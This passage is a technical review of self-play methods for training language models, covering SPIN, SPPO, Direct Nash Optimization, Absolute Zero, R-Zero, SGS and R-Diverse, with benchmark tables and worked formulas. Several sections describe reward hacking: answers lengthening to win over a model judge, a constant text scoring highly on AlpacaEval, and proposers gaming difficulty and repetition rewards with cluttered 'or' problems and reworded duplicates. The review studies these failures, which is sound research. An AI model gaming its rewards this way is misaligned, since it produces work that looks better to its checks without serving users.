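The SPIN experiments started from a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k and used 50,000 of that dataset's prompts. The table gives the average score, in percent, on six benchmarks with known answers, along with the individual scores for three of them. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. MT-Bench is a separate test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10.

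| Round | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 | 5.94 |
| 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 6.46 |
| 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 | 6.65 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 | 6.78 |
| 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 | not reported |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain, and the MMLU score fell slightly. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered the average to 57.2 percent, so the model had little left to learn by imitating it. DPO on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 reached 61.3 percent, and SPIN passed that score in its second round without any new data.

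Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits how good the model can become, a limit AlphaGo Zero did not have. In their experiment, the limit came from OpenAI's Turbo models, which generated the UltraChat dialogues used as the human answers. In one of their examples, the starting model invents exact percentages for how commuters travel in Southampton, while the dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about lacking current data. After one round of training, the model gives the same disclaimer. Such disclaimers are typical of chatbots, and learning to use them may explain part of the gain on TruthfulQA.

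### Why SPIN becomes unstable

SPIN does not always level off as smoothly as it did in that experiment. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SPIN's average score peaked at the second iteration and then fell. They attribute the drop to the loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores given to the dataset's answer and the model's own. When the two answers are identical, the scores cancel and the loss is log 2 whatever the parameters are, so it no longer constrains the model.

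Their method, SPACE, scores each answer separately. With one model-written answer for each dataset answer, and with $r$ for the logarithm of the new version's probability divided by the old version's, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For two identical answers, this is smallest at $r = 0$, where the new version gives the answer the same probability as the old one, so training preserves a good match. Wang and colleagues tested SPACE on Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B and report gains of up to about 12 points on individual benchmarks, such as from 23.6 to 35.9 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. SPACE trained on 50,000 dataset answers also beat ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000.

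The explanation is weaker than the remedy because it relies on the extreme case where the two answers are identical. A model that has matched the dataset will still usually word its answers differently. When the answers differ but are drawn from the same probabilities, SPIN's average loss does have its minimum at the current model. The training signal becomes faint near the target but does not vanish.

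Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are unconnected with GAMESMITH despite the similar names, offer a different diagnosis in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They point out that SPIN's scores have no upper limit, so training can keep pushing them apart. In their SPIN runs, the size of the updates began near 10,000 and quickly dropped to about 0.0001. Their method, SPIF, pulls the scores of dataset answers towards a fixed positive number and those of model-written answers towards a fixed negative one.

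They also reran the older methods on newer models, with five random seeds. The table gives the average score, in percent, on their four benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), after three rounds for the self-play methods.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
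| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN did no better here than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' results less than it seems to, because their model gained only 1.7 points on these four benchmarks. Most of its improvement came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which the table leaves out. Their model had also been fine-tuned on the dataset beforehand, so ordinary fine-tuning could help it less. SPACE and SPIF outperformed SPIN with all three models, but by 2 points at most.

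### A model that marks its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove the ceiling by using no reference answers after the first stage. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A fixed model then wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each and scored every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO, and the resulting model answered and scored the next set of prompts.

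Under the marking instructions, an answer can earn up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The same model writes and marks the answers, so training can improve both skills, whereas a conventional reward model stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues report that the model's marks came to agree better with human rankings.

The answers improved too, as judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, GPT-4 chose the model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.9 percent of cases after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4 percent after one round of self-rewarding and 20.4 percent after two. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, the one-round model won 55.5 percent against the initial fine-tuned model and lost 11.7 percent; the rest were ties. The two-round model won 47.7 percent against the one-round model and lost 12.5 percent.

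Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. A model that cannot solve a problem is also poor at grading solutions to it. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge its solutions one step at a time. It also describes an earlier extension in which the model evaluates its own judgements.

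*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, but it analyses a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives an answer. With this reward, each round makes likely answers more likely without adding outside information, which is consistent with the lack of progress in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues' method uses a written score out of five, which can differ from this probability, so guarantees for the simpler reward do not automatically apply to it.

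### Preferences that go round in a circle

DPO and most other preference training assume that every answer has a single score $r$. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

An answer then wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when it has the higher score. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then $r_A > r_B > r_C$, so A must usually beat C.

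Groups of people can easily have cyclic preferences, even when each person is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a decisive disadvantage of score-based models is that they exclude such cycles.

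Munos and colleagues, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), therefore drop the scores and work directly with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. Two policies each write an answer to the same prompt, and each receives as its payoff the probability that its answer is preferred. The payoffs always add up to 1 and both players have the same options, so the guarantee for symmetric zero-sum games applies. An equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

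$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

so no other policy beats it more than half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives the existence of such a policy from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

With the three summaries, the equilibrium is to give each one a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any single summary would lose two thirds of its comparisons with one of the others. No other strategy beats this random mixture on average, but it does not settle the readers' disagreement, and each reader will still often get the summary they rank last.

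### One update by hand

Wu and colleagues' method, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), or SPPO, looks for this equilibrium by having a policy compete with itself. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes several answers to every prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. Training then minimises

$$\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta \left(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]^2,$$

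where $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the answer's win rate against the current policy and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An answer that wins more than half the time becomes more probable, and one that wins less often becomes less probable. The loss approximates the exact update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\,(P(y \succ \pi_t) - 1/2)},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

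Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and that identical answers each win half the time. The policy starts with 60 percent A, 20 percent B and 20 percent C, and $\eta$ is 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Win rate against the policy | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.5 | $e^{0}$ = 1.000 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.3 | $e^{-0.2}$ = 0.819 | 0.162 |
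| C | 0.20 | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 | $e^{0.2}$ = 1.221 | 0.242 |

Before rescaling, the new values add up to $Z = 1.008$. C gains because it beats A, the most common answer. Once C is common enough, B starts to gain, and then A does again.

Further exact updates would move the policy around the equilibrium in ever wider circles. The product of the three probabilities measures how close the policy is to the equilibrium, since it is largest, at about 0.037, when all three are equal. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so the three factors multiply to 1, and the update changes the product only by dividing it by $Z^3$. Away from the equilibrium, $Z$ is always greater than 1, because the average of an exponential exceeds the exponential of the average. The product therefore falls with every update, here from 0.0240 to 0.0234.

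### The last version or the average

The average over all the versions behaves much better, because the stretches in which the policy favours A, B or C balance out. To use this average, one would keep every version and pick one at random for each prompt. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theoretical guarantee of a related method, *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset and colleagues, 2024), covers only such a mixture. In SPIF, Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their framework. The average's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, provided the scores are bounded and the steps get smaller as $K$ grows.

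In practice, researchers test and use the last version of the policy. It can also converge when there is no cycle. If one answer beats every other and the steps are small enough, the policy settles on that answer. When there are cycles, the last version needs something to keep it near a fixed policy, so Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for moving away from the initial one. The game then has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains against a blend of the current and initial policies, and its last version reaches the equilibrium when a table can list every answer's probability.

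The example with three answers shows why an anchor helps. Suppose the initial policy gave each answer a third of the time, and each round begins by blending a tenth of that policy back in. The blend multiplies the current probabilities raised to the power 0.9 by the initial ones raised to the power 0.1, then rescales. This changes 60, 20 and 20 percent to about 57, 21 and 21. Applying the update from there gives a product of 0.0256, so the policy has moved closer to the equilibrium. But the anchor also changes the game's equilibrium. If the initial policy had strongly favoured A, the final policy would favour A more than the preferences justify.

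*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes SPPO as the special case of Nash learning in which the reference policy is the current policy. Each round limits how far the policy can move, but nothing keeps it close to the starting policy. The lack of a fixed reference matters only if preferences form cycles often enough to affect training, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not test whether they do.

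### Imitation under another name

Li and colleagues argue that SPIN, SPPO and several related methods are all forms of adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics. One learner looks for a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the robot's, and the robot then learns to earn that reward. When no reward can separate them, the robot acts like the expert. Chen and colleagues had already noted the resemblance, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) compares SPIN with generative adversarial imitation learning, the best-known method of this kind. The main difference is that SPIN computes the reward from the policy's own probabilities and so needs only one network.

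That SPIN imitates is plain from its dataset. The argument about SPPO is more surprising, because SPPO has no expert answers. Li and colleagues count every answer partly as an example to copy and partly as one to avoid, in proportion to its win rate $w$. Write $r$ for the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one. A method of the SPIF type pulls $r$ towards a positive target $a$ for good examples and towards $-a$ for bad ones, and some algebra gives

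$$w\,(r-a)^2 + (1-w)\,(r+a)^2 = \big(r - 2a(w - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^2 + \text{a term without } r.$$

When $2a = \eta$, the squared term on the right is SPPO's loss. SPPO therefore trains a model to imitate those of its own responses that the preference model scores higher.

Li and colleagues conclude that the imitation target limits what such methods can reach, and that existing self-play algorithms for language models cannot improve indefinitely. Their conclusion holds for SPIN, but SPPO is limited more by its preference model's mistakes than by any writer's skill. People and models can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so a preference model can favour answers that appear in no dataset. The argument also does not cover games such as those in SPIRAL, where the rules determine the reward and the model has no one to imitate.

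### Whose preferences the model learns

If the preference model limits how much a language model can improve, it matters a great deal where the preferences come from, and they seldom come directly from people. According to *S-SPPO* (2026), SPPO uses a ready-made reward model such as PairRM to choose the winning and losing answers. The paper also criticises SPPO for accepting the size of the reported preference without correction, and adjusts it by how similar in meaning the two answers are. Wu and colleagues concluded that SPPO can align models more closely with human preferences, but much of their evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, where a language model judges the answers.

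Direct Nash Optimization relies more on a stronger model. In theory, it rewards an answer by its win rate against the current policy, much as SPPO does. The practical version samples several answers from the policy and adds one from a stronger teacher model. The teacher rates them all, and DPO trains the policy on pairs with clearly different ratings. Tsai and colleagues report that Rosset and colleagues' largest run brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the teacher.

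Tsai and colleagues rebuilt the practical version and ran it for three rounds on two other models, with GPT-4o as the teacher. The win rates below are against GPT-4o, which also served as the judge, and include AlpacaEval's statistical correction for answer length. Lengths are average character counts.

| Round | Llama 3.1 8B: win rate | Length | Mistral 7B: win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
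| Start | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |

After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version. But Llama's answers also grew in length by more than two thirds, and Mistral's grew more than fivefold. The teacher's ratings had no control for length, and Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the correction still works for answers this long. They say that reward hacking would look like this, but that the growth does not prove it. Mistral's win rate against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, stopped rising after the second round.

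Much of the gain seems to come from the teacher's answers and not from self-play alone. In a separate set of runs on Llama, removing the teacher's answers from the full method lowered the score from 43.9 to 37.0 percent and eliminated more than half of the improvement over the starting model. Each configuration had only one run, so the exact share is uncertain.

The results are harder to interpret because GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the final comparison. The trained model may therefore have learned to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly, which could include persuasive wrong ones. Tsai and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured models trained on the judge's own output by about 24 percent on average. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, the 8-billion-parameter model kept only 62 percent of its gain. GPT-4o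 still judged the final comparison, so the drop could reflect either worse ratings or less resemblance to GPT-4o.

Tsai and colleagues did not ask people which answers they preferred. Yuan and colleagues did run a human comparison for self-rewarding models, but they judged the answers themselves. SPIN's six main benchmarks need no model judge because their questions have known answers, but they mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so a model could improve on them without getting closer to what its users want. High scores from a model judge are not reliable evidence that a model has gotten closer either. In one study that Tsai and colleagues cite, a program that returned the same specially written text to every prompt had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0.

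## Setting problems for a copy to solve

Running a program is a more reliable way to check answers than asking a language model, and *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole training loop on this. A single model, given no set of problems to practise on, wrote short Python programs, turned them into puzzles and solved them, and the Python interpreter checked every answer.

### Three puzzles from one program

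Each puzzle is built from a program, an input and the output that Python returns for that input. The solver has to supply whichever part is missing. For example, if the program adds up the even numbers in a list, the input [1, 2, 3, 4] gives the output 6.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 6.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. The list [6] would also be correct, because the checker runs the program on the solver's input and only compares outputs.
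- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and writes a program. That program must also work on the hidden pairs, so storing the visible answers is not enough.

For a deduction or abduction puzzle, the model in the proposer role sees a few earlier puzzles and is told to make a different one. It writes a program and an input, and Python then runs the program. Zhao and colleagues discard the program if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a package that could harm the system, or gives different outputs on two runs. For an induction puzzle, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one program at the start, which returns its input unchanged.

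The proposer never states the output, so it cannot supply a wrong answer. Every puzzle also has a solution. In abduction, for example, the proposer's own input is a solution, much as Alice showed that a task was possible by completing it first. The proposer's reward is meant to prevent puzzles that have a solution but teach the solver nothing.

Both roles share the same parameters. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. Zhao and colleagues compute each advantage relative to the average reward for that role and type of puzzle, which gives six averages. SPIRAL's running averages for each game and seat serve the same purpose.

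### Absolute Zero's results

The table gives average scores in percent before and after training. The coding average covers three benchmarks and the mathematics average covers six. The overall score is the mean of these two averages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
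| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Mathematics scores improved much more than coding scores, although every puzzle was about code. Zhao and colleagues also point out that larger models gained more. Low starting scores probably explain some of this. The 14-billion-parameter Coder model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion one, which suggests that its starting score understated its ability.

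The trained 7B Coder model scored 50.4 overall, against 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human-made problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that starting point, about the same as Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model (46.7).

Zhao and colleagues make a similar comparison for transfer between subjects. Models trained on human-made coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, while the two main Absolute Zero models gained 10.9 and 15.2. But four of the six comparison models started from the instruction-tuned version, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder model gained about 4 points, so Absolute Zero's advantage is smaller than the averages suggest.

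Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, the ordinary 7B model still scored 45.4 percent overall, achieving 80 percent of the full gain. Giving the proposer a fixed prompt instead of one containing earlier puzzles did more harm, lowering the score to 43.8 percent.

### Which problems earn the most

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer according to the solve rate $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that are correct:

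$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model that sets the problems gets no reward for those the solver always or never gets right, because the solver learns nothing from a group of identical rewards. For the rest, it gets more reward for harder problems.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different rule for mathematics problems written in ordinary language. No program can supply the answers to these, so R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that agree with this answer, the proposer receives

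$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

less a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. Huang and colleagues justify this with a result that ties the solver's room for improvement to the variance of its reward, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is also largest at one half.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Guided Self-Play, or SGS. SGS also uses $1-s$, but gives no reward for the easiest 30 percent of problems in each batch and multiplies the result by a quality score $g$ between 0 and 1. The table compares the three rules for eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty.

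| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.875 × g |
| 4/8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × g, or 0 if among the easiest 30 percent |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 × g, or 0 if among the easiest 30 percent |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A solve rate of 0 cannot occur in R-Zero because at least one attempt always gives the most common answer. A rate of 1/8 in R-Zero means that all eight answers were different, which often points to a badly posed question, whereas in Absolute Zero it means that one attempt out of eight was right.

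The $1-s$ rule is less extreme than the table makes it look, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the proposer's average reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8.$$

The first term is the average of $1-s$, and the second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. The difference is largest at $p \approx 0.26$, so on average the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Individual rewards still depend on luck. A problem with a 2 percent chance of success has a 15 percent chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, and if exactly one attempt succeeds, the proposer gets the top reward of 0.875.

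### R-Zero's loop

R-Zero uses two models, a proposer and a solver, that start from the same parameters. The proposer trains for 5 steps while the solver stays fixed. It then writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which 3 to 7 of 10 answers agree. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, and the cycle repeats.

Three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 percent to between 49.1 and 49.9 percent, depending on the table in the paper. Qwen3-8B-Base improved by about 5 points, and two Octothinker models improved by 2 to 3. Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, at least for the smaller Qwen model, which reached only 45.0 percent with questions from an untrained proposer. For the larger Qwen model, questions from an untrained proposer were enough to produce about two thirds of the gain.

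Huang and colleagues also tried sharing parameters between the two roles, as Absolute Zero does. The shared model peaked at 47.3 percent after the first round and then declined, while the separate models improved for three rounds. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. This would be less of a problem in Absolute Zero, where the solver's confidence doesn't affect the answer key.

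In Huang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero scored about 3 points higher than Absolute Zero. The two methods also differ in subject matter, in how they check answers, and in whether the problem setter and solver share parameters, so the result does not show that R-Zero's reward rule is better.

### A proposer that learned to write clutter

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both reward a proposer mainly for the difficulty of its problems, so it can earn as much from a pointlessly hard problem as from a useful one. Bailey and colleagues tested such a proposer over a much longer run than earlier studies had used. They worked in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

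The targets were 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate level, that a program had translated into Lean. The researchers removed problems that existing provers solved easily and many that were false because of translation errors. The solver, the proposer and the scorer all began as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes no progress on a target that the solver never proves, so SGS adds simpler, related problems intended to help the solver reach it. In each round, the solver attempts every target eight times. For each target still unsolved, the proposer writes one of these simpler problems, which the solver also attempts eight times. The solver then learns from its correct proofs, but only on problems where at most half the attempts succeeded.

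A third role, the Guide, scores each new problem. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether the problem includes unnecessary assumptions (1 if it does, 0 if not). The score is

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big),$$

but any problem with a complexity of 3 or 4 gets 0. A fairly relevant problem (4) with a simple conclusion (1) and no wasted assumptions scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 out of 8, or 0.75. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 × 0.75, or about 0.66. Bailey and colleagues then rescale the rewards within each batch.

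Without the Guide, the proposer drifted towards problems whose conclusions were long statements joined by "or". The share of such problems rose to over 80 percent, compared with less than 10 percent among the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. An "or" statement is true if any part of it is true, so the proposer could probably adjust the difficulty by hiding one provable claim among several others. The solver would find it only some of the time, which is what the reward favours, but would learn nothing useful for the target.

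At the same point, after about 4 million generated outputs, the proposer began producing many more problems that the solver could train on. This was its best result so far by the usual measure, but the extra problems did not help the solver prove more targets.

With the Guide, the length of the conclusions and the share of "or" statements stayed close to those of the targets. In one example, the target concerns the sides of a triangle, and the proposer wrote a version that assumes their lengths are in a particular order. A proof by cases needs that assumption, so the simpler problem was a step towards the target.

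Bailey and colleagues designed the Guide to prevent clutter, so its success at this is not surprising. After a long trial, they identified flaws in the generated problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. The final instructions explicitly mention "or" clauses. People therefore supplied a description of what had gone wrong, though no example problems to imitate.

### What the longer run achieved

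Bailey and colleagues measured the share of targets solved at least once during training and fitted a curve to it:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of outputs generated so far, $R_0$ is the initial share, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ sets where the curve rises, and $B$ sets how steeply. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 7 percent above that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method tested, and SGS passed that method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

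After generating 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did at pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. But the small model had about 1,600 tries at each target, eight in each of 200 rounds, and trained on its successes along the way. The result therefore shows what a small model can achieve on a fixed set of problems with a large amount of computing, but not that it had become the better prover in general.

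The comparison with reinforcement learning is fairer because both methods kept attempting the same targets. Reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of them in 4 million outputs. SGS solved almost 10 percent of these, but it took 8 million outputs. It began solving them early in the run and continued steadily, which suggests that the stepping stones helped.

### How much the Guide adds

The version without the Guide had a fitted ceiling of 65.5 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the full method. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 percent with caution, because the ceiling typically varied by that much when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger. Leaving out the last 30 percent of the data also lowered the SGS ceiling by 1.6 percent, about as much as removing the Guide did. Refitting the curve does not measure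 how much the result would vary if they repeated the whole training run.

The actual scores are somewhat better evidence for the Guide, because the full method was ahead throughout training. But most of the method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning came from showing the proposer an unsolved target. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the targets and the Guide, the proposer still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

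The Guide might matter more in a longer run, since the clutter appeared only after several million outputs. It might also become inadequate because it does not learn. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest targets to require a Guide that learns which stepping stones work, for example by rewarding problems whose targets the solver soon proves.

### When the useful problems run out

The simplest way to stop a proposer from exploiting its reward is not to train it. For example, when AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, trains on a particular hard problem, a fixed Gemini model writes its practice problems, according to Bailey and colleagues.

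Bailey and colleagues tested a frozen proposer in their own set-up. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than a trained proposer, even one without the Guide. A frozen proposer keeps writing the same kinds of problem, and the solver soon masters them. Fewer problems are then worth training on, and once there are none, the solver trains only on the original targets, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

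This is compatible with the result in Absolute Zero, where leaving the proposer role untrained lowered the score by only 1.4 points. The two roles share parameters there, so an unrewarded proposer still changes as the solver learns. A separate, frozen model doesn't change, so it lacks that source of new problems.

Progress can also stop because the solver becomes too predictable. Bailey and colleagues tried training it with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The entropy of the solver's outputs, a measure of their variety, soon collapsed, and the solver wrote almost the same proof on every attempt. Eight nearly identical attempts usually all succeed or all fail, so most solve rates were 0 or 1. All three rules in the table give the proposer no reward at those rates, so it could not learn, and the combined method did no better than CISPO alone.

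Their usual training method avoided this. It discards problems that the solver already proves more than half the time and reinforces only correct proofs on the rest. The supply of new problems seemed to help keep the solver's outputs varied. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could also work with an added reward for variety or a KL penalty.

### The same problem in new words

A proposer can generate problems of the right difficulty that are still repetitive. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 percent after the third round, then fell to 42.9 percent, close to where it started. The 8B model's average fell from 54.7 to 53.1 percent.

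R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing the wording of questions within one batch. The penalty improved the score, which fell to 45.8 percent when Huang and colleagues removed it. But the proposer can avoid the penalty by repeating questions from earlier rounds, or by changing a question's story and keeping the mathematics. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits has the same mathematics as one about vehicles and their wheels.

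Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71 to 84 percent during R-Zero's training. The repetition penalty shrank over the same period, as if the questions were becoming more varied.

R-Diverse keeps a record of earlier questions and compares methods of solution instead of wording. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, and another model turns the function into a list of numbers. The similarity between two such lists shows how alike the solutions are. If $m$ is the new question's similarity to its closest match in the record and $\bar m$ its average similarity to the whole record, the penalty is

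$$0.5\,\max(0,\, m - 0.5) + 0.5\,\max(0,\, \bar m - 0.25).$$

The penalty for a question with $m = 0.9$ and $\bar m = 0.35$ is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. R-Diverse scales its difficulty reward to a maximum of 0.5, so the penalty cancels at least half of that reward. The first term discourages near copies, and the second discourages questions from areas the proposer has already covered heavily. Old questions also make up 30 percent of the solver's training set, so that it reviews them.

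With these changes, the 4B model improved for all five rounds and reached 52.6 percent, and the 8B model reached 56.5 percent. After three rounds, when R-Zero peaked, R-Diverse led by only 1.6 points on the 4B model and 0.7 on the 8B model, so its main benefit is that training can continue for longer. The 4B model's final score was 49.6 percent without the record-based penalty and the review of old questions, and 50.5 percent with the old comparison of wording.

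GPT-4o still judged 53 percent of R-Diverse's last questions to be equivalent to an earlier one, compared with 59 percent at the beginning. The method also depends on translating questions into code, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may not work in subjects that are hard to formalise.

*OCNR*, short for one-class novelty rewards, does not need this translation. It trains a small detector on problems the solver has already used, represented by the solver's internal activity, and penalises the proposer for writing problems that the detector recognises. The detector is "one-class" because it learns only from familiar problems and treats anything sufficiently unlike them as new. *OCNR* reports that this prevents the later decline on mathematics and coding tasks. It also measures how new a problem is to the solver, which is closer to what matters for training than a difference in wording.

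### Rewarding usefulness instead of difficulty

Two problems can be equally hard and new, but only one may help with the skills the developers want to improve. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to directly reward problems that help with those skills. The gradient for an example lists how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error on that example, and training moves the parameters against the gradient. If a new problem and a set of reference problems have similar gradients, a small training step on the new problem should also reduce the error on the reference problems.

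With $g$ for the new problem's gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$ for that of the references and $\eta$ for the size of the step, the reduction in the reference error is approximately $\eta \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$. *CompassPlay* removes the effect of the gradients' lengths and rewards only their direction:

$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

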